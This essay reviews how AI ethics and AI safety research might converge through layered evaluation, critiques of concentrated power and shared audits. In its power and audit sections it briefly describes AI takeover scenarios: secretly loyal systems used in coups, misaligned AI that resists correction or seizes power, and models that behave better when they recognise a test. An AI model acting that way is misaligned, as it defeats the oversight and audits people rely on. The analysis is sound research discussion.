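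Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give a more recent and systematic account in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of data workers. Scores ranged from 0, for no reported evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reporting on their own models averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The developers' reports published at release scored lower still, at 0.56.

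Part of the gap between developers and outsiders probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, while an outside study was included because it evaluated one of the subjects. The scores also measure detail, not quality.

The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, but reporting on environmental impact did not. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Only 8 per cent of developers' reports covered the working conditions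 of data labellers and content moderators. Outsiders can do little to fill that gap, because only the company knows whom it employed and on what terms.

Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations of effects on people and society because these depend on how someone deploys a model. They stayed almost entirely within what Weidinger and colleagues call the capability layer. They also left out tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, because those tests covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Both choices suited their purpose, but two years after Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating both kinds of risk within one framework, researchers could still map the evaluation of social impacts as a separate field.

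### How experts value research on people

The interaction layer depends on researchers willing to study people. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of the 93, 32 worked mainly on technical research, 26 on sociotechnical research (which includes psychology and human-computer interaction), 25 on governance, and 10 on philosophy or other conceptual questions. Respondents in every discipline valued research with human participants more than they practised it, and were especially keen on field rather than laboratory studies.

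They agreed less on how such research compares with the alternatives. Bo and colleagues described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be against each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers considering a serious, present risk rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.38 points smaller for a lesser risk and 0.33 points smaller for a future one. It was also 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers (p = .017, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two groups really agreed). Adding these coefficients together gives an estimated preference for each scenario:

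| Scenario | Type of risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | High, present | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction | High, future | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Erosion of programming skills | Low, present | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss of linguistic diversity | Low, future | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The estimates assume that the effects are additive. If they are, technical researchers also prefer to study people when the risk is biased decisions, but have almost no preference when it is extinction. In the extinction scenario, the methods involving people were red teaming by experts and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems, so the ratings provide little evidence about the value of studying ordinary users.

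Some of the reluctance is reasonable. Interviewees criticised existing trials for poor design and weak controls, and noted that developers update models too often for human studies to keep up. Other reasons seem to come from training and habit. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to a study only to make it look valid. Many respondents also lacked the time and money for such work.

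The sample limits the conclusions we can draw from this. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose participants had chosen a venue that mixes the two communities. More than 90 per cent of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry. Interviewees volunteered, so they were probably well disposed towards research on people. Bo and colleagues infer that the true divide is wider than the one they measured, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. The categories also do not match the two communities exactly, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area.

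### Evidence that arrives too late

Weidinger and colleagues accept the objection that evaluators can measure a system's effects on society only once society is using it. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. They also concede that retrospective assessments come too late to prevent the harms they record or to keep society from getting locked into a harmful technology.

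The strength of this objection depends on the harm. If trust in the media is slowly falling, late evidence is still useful, because a company can update its software and a government can act before trust falls further. After an engineered pandemic, the evidence would come too late to prevent it. The objection is therefore stronger in AI safety, where, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe, researchers mostly try to anticipate risks.

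For the systemic layer, Weidinger and colleagues suggest staged releases, comparisons with older technologies, and forecasts. A staged release can reveal frequent, limited harms, but a rare catastrophe would probably not occur during one, so an uneventful staged release is weak evidence of safety. Forecasts can include rare events, but they depend on assumptions. The most important assumption is how likely people are to build systems they cannot control, and the two communities disagree about it. Evaluation at the systemic layer lets them debate this question but provides little new evidence to settle it.

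System safety offers a different answer. As *Unsafe at any AUC* explains, engineers in this tradition try to show that a system will avoid losses in every state they can foresee, rather than keep the probability of a loss below some tolerable level. They also design the system so that people survive when something goes wrong, as car makers do with crashes. They can start this analysis before anyone uses the system, but it covers only the states they foresee, and a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. Weidinger and colleagues adopted the tradition's attention to context, but their own methods mostly measure or predict harm.

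### Three results and one decision

A model might readily explain how to make a toxin, while novices in a trial cannot follow its explanation and forecasters disagree about the consequences of releasing the model. Weidinger and colleagues say that no layer ranks above another and that evaluators should integrate the results from all layers, but they give no rule for doing so.

They do not settle this because a combined score can hide poor results for one group of users, and because deciding what is safe enough is a value judgement. They would leave that judgement to a legitimate process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a public deliberation. An industry researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed was also scornful of the "obsession with a single metric", and called such scales arbitrary.

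But a company still has to decide whether to release its model. Without agreed weights, the evidence that is cheapest to collect, usually a capability test, will probably count most. Developers could then adopt the whole scheme on paper and continue much as before. To avoid this, both groups of researchers would have to make concessions that the scheme allows but doesn't require. Safety researchers would have to accept that bad systemic results can hold back a model that has passed its capability tests. Ethics researchers would have to accept that a dangerous capability can justify delay, and a large share of the evaluators' attention, before it has hurt anyone.

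### Vague terms and exact recommendations

Another objection is that "sociotechnical safety" is too vague to guide anyone. Data & Society acknowledges that "sociotechnical" may be among the most misunderstood words in AI policy, and defines it as viewing society and technology as one coherent system. The US standards agency NIST has called AI systems inherently sociotechnical, while the UK government used the word for the infrastructure its AI Safety Institute would need to understand advanced AI. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the complex interactions between people and their technologies. People working in AI ethics or AI safety could endorse such a word without changing their work.

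*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines safety broadly and proposes to judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, whether they concern bias, privacy or the alignment of advanced systems. This removes an arbitrary division between these efforts, but people who disagree about which harms matter most will also disagree about the merits.

The three layers are more definite because they specify what to study and which methods to use, but researchers still place the same harm at different layers. Weidinger and colleagues put stereotypes in a model's output at the capability layer, while Xu and colleagues put bias under human interaction. This hardly matters to someone studying a single harm, but if a regulator required evidence from every layer, a company could present a capability test as a study of interaction.

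Engineers make the opposite complaint, that AI ethics recommendations are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the Scoping Argument and connect it to the field's focus on criticising whole social systems.

Layered evaluation answers part of the complaint. It relies on operationalisation, which means turning a broad concept into something measurable. For example, "misinformation" can be measured as a rate of false answers, a change in participants' beliefs, and a trend in public trust. Engineers can use some of these measures directly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes a training technique called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators experience the consequences of an interaction with the model before giving feedback on it. This brings information about the effects on users into training.

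Other recommendations cannot take this form. An engineer cannot tell from a measured fall in public trust which change to the model would restore it, and perhaps no change would. Some communities may not want evaluators to study them at all, because inclusion can mean surveillance. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that sorting people into fixed categories of race or gender can distort the effects an evaluator wants to understand. The right response may then be to redesign the product, change a hospital's procedures or not deploy the system. These responses are often specific, and they seem impractical only to someone who expects every recommendation to change the model. Safety researchers would have to give up that expectation, and ethics researchers would have to accept imperfect measures of harms they would rather describe in full.

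Someone also has to choose what to measure. Weidinger and colleagues say that every evaluation reflects the values of the people who conduct it, and that harms go unnoticed when the affected communities are not involved. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting between safety and ethics researchers, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, notes in its own account that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups.

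Weidinger and colleagues would give model developers the main responsibility for capability tests, application developers for studies of interaction, and governments and other outsiders for evaluating systemic effects. But one company often develops both the model and the application, and it also holds the data on how people use them. Evaluators at the systemic layer could find that a few such companies capture most of the value from AI. They would record this as another effect of the technology, but it may also explain why the companies' own reports cover so little.

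## Concentrated power and structural harm

Another way to unite AI ethics and AI safety is to blame the people who control AI. On this view, biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and even human extinction have a common cause: a few companies and governments make choices about AI for everyone, and nobody can stop them. If that is right, the two communities could confront this concentration of power together instead of arguing over which harms matter most.

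### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers often divide the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories concern only the last step before the harm. This focus leads policymakers to correct one party, by making an engineer more careful or keeping a malicious person away from the technology. This often changes little, because the next person in the same position faces the same pressures.

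Structural harm arises from incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, and no single fault or wrongdoer is enough to cause it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, though historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

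AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. Suppose it helps one state track another's missiles and submarines. The other state, fearing that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. This could start a war even if neither side used AI weapons.

Social structures also affect how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

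A harm can be structural even if somebody is to blame. Uber's engineers made a bad decision when they switched off that brake, and other engineers under the same pressure might well have made it too. But talk of structure can obscure their responsibility. In a discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, so an ethics researcher who wants to hold Uber responsible might distrust the word.

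The idea soon reached AI ethics. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) contrasted a structural approach with an "agency" approach, which holds specific actors responsible for what they do with AI. "Agency" here has its social science meaning, not the AI sense of how independently a system pursues goals. They thought that most work in AI ethics took the agency approach and that it missed a lot. For example, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the public and regulators focused on the illegal sharing of personal data, so political campaigns could keep using AI to target voters with data they had obtained legally.

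They also imagined an AI forecast that maize yields will fall by 20 per cent within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. Prices rise on the news, growers hoard their stocks, and people far away go hungry. The forecast is correct and each grower acts sensibly, so a regulator looking for an accident or a culprit would find neither.

### Three claims about power

People who blame AI's harms on power may mean that AI companies already have too much of it, that AI could help a small group seize control of a state, or that humanity could gradually lose its influence without anyone seizing power. These claims need different evidence, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the others.

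The complaint about companies comes mostly from AI ethics. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the AI Now Institute's report on the industry, describes a market that new companies entered without displacing the old ones. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Developers usually improve AI by using more data and computing power, which favours the companies that own the most of both. The AI Now Institute also uses "power" more broadly, to include the advantage that banks, employers and immigration authorities gain over people who cannot opt out of an automated decision or challenge it. It thinks the problem exists whether or not the technology works well, so both sceptics about AI's abilities and people who expect superintelligence can accept the complaint.

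People concerned with advanced AI worry about coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them and sell those systems to the army. A few insiders could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking, strategy or weapons design. All three routes require much more capable AI than the AI Now Institute's complaint does.

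In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. One of the six, David Krueger, had signed the statement by FAccT's executive committee in 2023. They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for one another. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

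If AI did this work better and more cheaply, each of these dependencies would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. An automated police force would not refuse an order to break up a protest. People might stay wealthy but lose influence, or AI-run businesses might eventually price them out of land and energy. Like the collective disempowerment that Chan and colleagues described, this could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

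Their case rests on mechanisms and historical comparisons, some of which are open to dispute. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong, and it also continued to tax its citizens. People who own shares in AI companies might also keep some influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical counterargument about the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Neither example is much of a guide to an economy that hardly needs human workers, because none has existed.

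A policy that reduces the harm described in one of the three claims may not reduce the others, and may make them worse. Breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce corporate power but might not slow gradual disempowerment, since a hundred small companies can replace their staff with AI as quickly as five big ones. Nationalising the industry would end the companies' dominance but might make a coup easier.

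### How ordinary harms could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the most direct attempt to connect the harms that ethics researchers study with human extinction. It distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. In the best-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips wipes out humanity because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI harms add up and interact, weakening society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

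The distinction matters to the dispute between the communities. Kasirzadeh recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, explaining his fears about AI in 2023, said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is correct, some of Gebru's concerns could be existentially serious.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another, to explain how harms compound. A disturbance, such as an error in one AI model, spreads through whatever depends on that model. It may grow as it spreads, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because its effects feed back and strengthen the original disturbance. For instance, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round also leaves people less willing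 to trust the authorities in an emergency. Beyond some threshold, a shock that society would once have absorbed can make several systems fail together.

Concentration can make such failures more likely. The AI Now Institute points out that if banks, hospitals and schools all use the same cloud provider, a single outage could affect them all. This is one of the few cases where concerns about market power and about collapse involve the same mechanism.

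Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights have damaged society. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow. Years of fabricated news have left people unable to agree on what is happening, so governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

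The scenario makes the mechanism easier to follow, but it is a thought experiment and provides no estimate of how likely such a collapse is. Its trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is unclear how much the accumulated harms contribute. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

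Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that ignoring it would not make anyone safer. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring many sectors for early signs of instability, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Researchers would still have to find the thresholds, which Kasirzadeh leaves to future work.

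*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as a single category, in which many actors cause a catastrophe that none of them intended. The two are similar, but they predict different things. Kasirzadeh, writing on accumulative risk, expects society to become fragile and then collapse. Kulveit and colleagues, writing on gradual disempowerment, think the economy could grow impressively while people lose control of it, so a regulator who watched only for instability might miss the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, observes that they both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's account, because a society with failing power grids and markets would also struggle to build and run advanced AI.

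The accumulative hypothesis gives safety researchers a reason to care about present harms, but ethics researchers may not like that reason because it ranks harms by how much they weaken society as a whole. A biased risk score that keeps someone in jail is a serious injustice, yet it probably does little to make a power grid fail. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. A funder who accepted the hypothesis and cared only about extinction could therefore support research on disinformation and still ignore biased risk scores.

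### The case for a single coalition

Some people argue that present harms and possible catastrophes both stem from the power of a handful of AI companies to take risks with other people's lives without oversight. They conclude that checking that power would reduce both, so AI ethics and AI safety should form one political coalition, even if the two fields never agree on what AI will be able to do.

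If language models are stochastic parrots, the companies building them are using talk of superintelligence to distract the public from unreliable products and to attract money and influence. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's survival. In either case the same executives make the decisions, and lawsuits, competition law, limits on computing power and public pressure could restrain them.

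Advocates of a coalition also think that each community has something the other lacks. Ethics researchers identified corporate power as a problem early and have been better at deflating hype. Safety researchers bring urgency and an interest in regulating research before it leads to a product. Members of the coalition could continue their separate work and would cooperate where they want the same thing, above all in slowing the development of the riskiest systems.

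### Whether power is the cause

Concentrated power helps explain some harms. A company that faces neither strong competitors nor an effective regulator can sell a faulty product, train on people's work without asking, and leave others to deal with the consequences. Concentrated power explains misalignment less well, because the decisive hypothesis is about what a highly capable system would do, regardless of who owns it. Even if a thousand small laboratories replaced today's large ones and each answered to a democratic government, a highly capable system trained by one of them could still cause a catastrophe if it pursued a harmful goal and resisted correction.

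One reply is that unaccountable companies are more likely to build such a system and to release it without adequate tests. That is plausible, but it makes power only one contributor to the risk. Aligning the system is also technically difficult, and a careful, accountable laboratory could fail because it did not know how to do it.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* drew a more specific link between seizing power and losing control of AI, arguing that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. This gives safety researchers who have never worried much about politics a good reason to oppose concentrated power.

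An ambiguity in the word "power" weakens the argument on the ethics side. A small landlord who rejects a tenant because of a faulty screening program has power over that tenant but no decisive control over AI, and the company that wrote the program may be small too. The harm comes from an unequal relationship, and such relationships would survive in a market with many competitors. The AI Now Institute criticises both such inequality and the dominance of large technology companies. A coalition that targeted only the large companies would overlook many of the local decisions that ethics researchers study.

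The argument is more convincing if it refers to unchecked power rather than concentrated power, because then it covers the landlord as well as the large laboratory. But "unchecked power" applies to so much that it is less useful for deciding what to do first.

### Dispersing control and centralising it

Whether a check on power reduces both kinds of harm depends on the check. The AI Now Institute supports breaking up large technology firms, which would divide power among more companies. This could also increase competition, one of the main structural causes of harm in AI. Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake partly because they feared comparison with rivals. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues regard the race between AI developers, and especially between countries, as a systemic risk because it leads them to compromise on safety and ethics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American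 defence official Bob Work, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. If each side reasons this way, both can end up with weapons that neither wanted. Dividing power can also make misuse more likely, because more people then have access to a dangerous system's capabilities.

Kasirzadeh suggests that decisive risks call for central measures like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict rules for development. Centralising control would leave fewer groups racing and give someone the authority to stop a dangerous project. But whoever ran the central project would have much of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

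A government that restrains AI companies also gains power. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. If people lose their jobs to AI and the state supports them with taxes on AI profits, they depend on the state instead of on companies. The state no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less influence over it. This moves the problem from the economy to politics, where it may be harder to fix.

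These objections are strongest against proposals that only move power from one place to another. Rules that bind every developer restrain companies without adding competitors. The AI Now Institute calls for a "zero trust" agenda that clearly prohibits the most harmful uses and does not rely on companies to assess themselves. A safety researcher could also support such rules for dangerous research. Control over the use of a dangerous system can also be spread while the system itself stays in few hands. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers share access to their strongest systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Kasirzadeh would combine central oversight of advanced AI with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector. Under such arrangements, anyone trying to seize power would need the cooperation of people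 in several institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up in countries where citizens have the least influence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful, and cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty is encouraging, but governments had less reason to cheat on it than they would on one that limited their economic growth or military strength.

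People who agree on restraining AI companies may still disagree about how far to go. Someone who thinks AI will only ever do limited damage should weigh that damage against the benefits, as we do with most technologies. Someone who expects a substantial chance of extinction may want to ban the research. Advocates of a coalition reply that this disagreement matters little as long as both sides think the present course is too dangerous, because both want to move in the same direction. That is a reasonable basis for a campaign, but the coalition would split once the first rules had passed.

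### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. People can cite concerns about concentrated power to argue for or against publishing the weights.

| Concern | Reason to release the weights | Reason to withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate power | Users no longer need the developer's permission, and outsiders can study the model | Large companies still own the data centres and the routes to customers |
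| Coups | No small group has the capability to itself | Plotters can remove safeguards that might have made the model refuse |
| Gradual disempowerment | People and communities can adapt AI to their own purposes | Cheap, widely available AI may replace human workers faster |
| Accumulative risk | Society relies less on a single supplier | Criminals gain a tool for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation |
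| Loss of control | More researchers can look for dangerous behaviour | Nobody can recall the model if they find it |

Concern about corporate power is a weaker reason to release AI models than it appears. The AI Now Institute argues that AI start-ups cannot grow or reach customers without the large companies' infrastructure. Releasing a free model does not remove this dependence, and may increase demand for the computers those companies rent out. Release does more to prevent a coup, but only if the released model is nearly as good as the best one insiders keep for themselves.

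The case for withholding a model's weights is strongest when the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, small private laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. That danger comes from a capability spreading to people whom nobody supervises, not from concentrated power. A company that withholds such a model protects both the public and its own business, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which purpose mattered more.

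A sensible policy would therefore differ between models. Publishing a model that can do little harm gives more people control over the technology, but publishing a very dangerous one creates a risk that no later law can undo. To apply this policy, people have to judge how capable each model is and how capable the next one will be. The coalition was supposed to make agreement on such questions unnecessary. Yet two members who blame the same companies for the same reasons could still vote differently on a bill to restrict open weights if only one of them thinks AI could help an amateur start a pandemic.

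Intermediate options include letting independent researchers examine a model without publishing it. These reduce the developer's control over what the public learns, but the developer still decides who may use the model. An open-source developer would consider that a poor substitute for release.

### Priorities each side would give up

If safety researchers accepted power as a shared cause, they would have to stop trusting a few careful developers. Some have hoped that a well-intentioned company would reach advanced AI first and use its lead to make the technology safe. The AI Now Institute does not consider trust in companies' benevolence a credible option. Safety researchers can find their own reason to agree in the literature on coups. The leaders of a careful company would be as well placed to seize power as anyone else, and even leaders with good intentions could change their minds or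 be replaced. Safety researchers could still work at such a company and advise it, but they could no longer treat its lead over competitors as sufficient protection, and they would have to support outside restraints that might slow it down.

They would also have to draw on more kinds of expertise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more historians and social scientists to work on AI risk, because these researchers study how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone intending them. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues want to measure, such as how much people still influence laws and corporate decisions, lies outside the training of most machine-learning engineers.

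Ethics researchers would have to give up their doubt that future capabilities matter. The AI Now Institute describes artificial general intelligence as a mythology that serves the companies claiming to build it, and regards debate about "hypothetical worlds" as a distraction. Companies may well benefit from such talk, but that doesn't affect whether their systems will be able to replace soldiers, officials and most other workers. If the systems can do so, their owners could gain far more power than any technology company has today. Ethics researchers can accept this without believing that extinction is likely, and can still criticise exaggerated claims, but they would have to treat forecasts of AI capabilities as evidence about who will hold power.

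It would also mean accepting that weakening the largest companies is not always an improvement. If breaking up a laboratory would create several rivals with less money for security and more reason to hurry, an ethics researcher might have to argue for keeping it intact and insist on stricter supervision.

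## Shared audits and accountability

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety could support the same audits of AI companies for different reasons. One might want to expose a discriminatory hiring tool, another to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. For accountability, an identifiable party must also explain the audit's result and face consequences for it. Under this proposal, the two communities would agree on such procedures but could still disagree about why AI is dangerous.

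### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to explain how judges with different philosophies can decide cases together. They agree on the result, and perhaps on a narrow rule, without settling the deeper principle. Similarly, two voters can support the same law to protect an endangered species, one for the species' own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine.

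Maas and Stix brought this idea to AI policy in 2021. They think such an agreement is suitable when people are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon and face a practical problem that cannot wait. They think the dispute between people focused on near-term and long-term AI meets both conditions, but acknowledge that this is a judgement that someone who finds AI's problems less urgent could reject.

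Maas and Stix base their case for cooperation partly on history. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and Maas and Stix think the divided field missed a chance to influence policy. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s were more successful. They agreed on concrete goals, persuaded American officials, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. But these scientists also shared a theory of nuclear deterrence. They had more in common than AI ethics and AI safety do, so their success is weak evidence that a coalition can last without a shared theory.

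Maas and Stix describe three ways in which an incompletely theorised agreement can fail:

- **It can be brittle.** People who never discussed why they agree cannot tell which new question will divide them.
- **It can be premature.** By settling quickly on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another.
- **It can be vague.** If everyone endorses "responsible AI development", nobody has to do anything, and people may stop discussing the disagreements that the phrase hides.

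The proposed remedy for vagueness is to tie the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests. "AI companies should face audits" is too vague by this standard. The AI ethics and AI safety communities would have to agree on what auditors examine, what they can see, who appoints them and what happens if a system fails.

### Scope and criteria

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure that a company's own auditors can follow while their colleagues are still building a product. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the critics who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, were on the team of nine behind the paper. The auditors start with the product's purpose and the people it could hurt. They then identify who is responsible for each part, collect documents, run tests, and decide with the developers whether the remaining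 risks are acceptable. Unlike outsiders who study a product already on the market, they can stop a harmful one before it reaches anyone.

AI ethics also supplied much of the documentation used in audits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list model cards and datasheets among the field's practical auditing methods. Model cards describe a model's intended uses and limits, and datasheets document training data. They see safety cases as the counterpart in AI safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them.

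A safety case shifts the burden of proof from the auditor to the developer. In a typical bias audit, the auditor has to find a fault, whereas a safety case requires the developer to explain why a serious fault is unlikely, and the auditor looks for gaps in the explanation. This method can also be used for harms that are not catastrophic. A regulator could ask the maker of a hiring tool for a documented argument that the tool does not disadvantage disabled applicants, and reject the tool if the argument was poor.

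Safety researchers usually define the scope of an audit by capability. They test whether a model could, for example, help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and compare the result with a threshold the developer set in advance. Ethics researchers more often start from a particular use and the people it affects. One audit could do both, but it would need more time and two kinds of expertise.

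Audit criteria can come from the company's own promises or from an outside standard. The auditors Raji and colleagues describe check a product against the company's declared principles. According to a summary on GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) page, developers commit under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to describing how they intend a model to behave. An auditor can compare that description with the model's behavior.

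A company that writes its own criteria can also write them too loosely for an auditor to establish whether it met them. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

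### What auditors can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal workings to search for inputs that make it misbehave and to study how it produces an answer. They can also train the model further, which may bring back a dangerous ability that the developer's training suppressed but did not remove. Auditors also benefit from what the paper calls outside-the-box access, meaning documents, information about training data, and the results of the developer's own tests.

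The paper appeared at FAccT, the AI ethics conference, but its authors included Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Alan Chan, all of whom have worked on or campaigned about the risks of advanced AI. They asked for access that both communities need. An ethics researcher who finds that a tool rejects more women than men can use training records to find out why, and a safety researcher can use them to check whether a model was trained on the test questions.

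*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is compatible with this view, although it seems opposed to it. It presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, but a minimum need not be enough for every purpose. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring system, which processes a test application like any other, but much less safe to assume of an advanced model that might recognise a test and behave better during it.

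Giving auditors deeper access creates different risks in the two kinds of audit. Someone could steal a powerful model's weights from a careless auditor, while a hiring tool's records contain applicants' personal information, which could leak. In either case, the company could reduce the risk by having auditors work on its premises or through a restricted connection. The company would then control the conditions of the audit, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

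### Independence, publication and consequences

Internal auditors know the product well but depend on the company for their careers. Outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities, such as METR, are more independent, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions can invite someone else next time. Journalists and academics who investigate a deployed hiring tool need nobody's permission, but usually see only its results. Greater independence therefore tends to come with less access, and a legal right to inspect a system is the most obvious way to get both.

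*AI auditing* (Birhane et al., 2024) compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, civil society groups, consultants and academics, and found that only some led to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from this review that auditors need to ask why they are assessing a system and what they hope to achieve, as well as how to assess it. An auditor who wants a company to withdraw a tool needs evidence that a court or regulator will accept, which may differ from what an academic journal requires.

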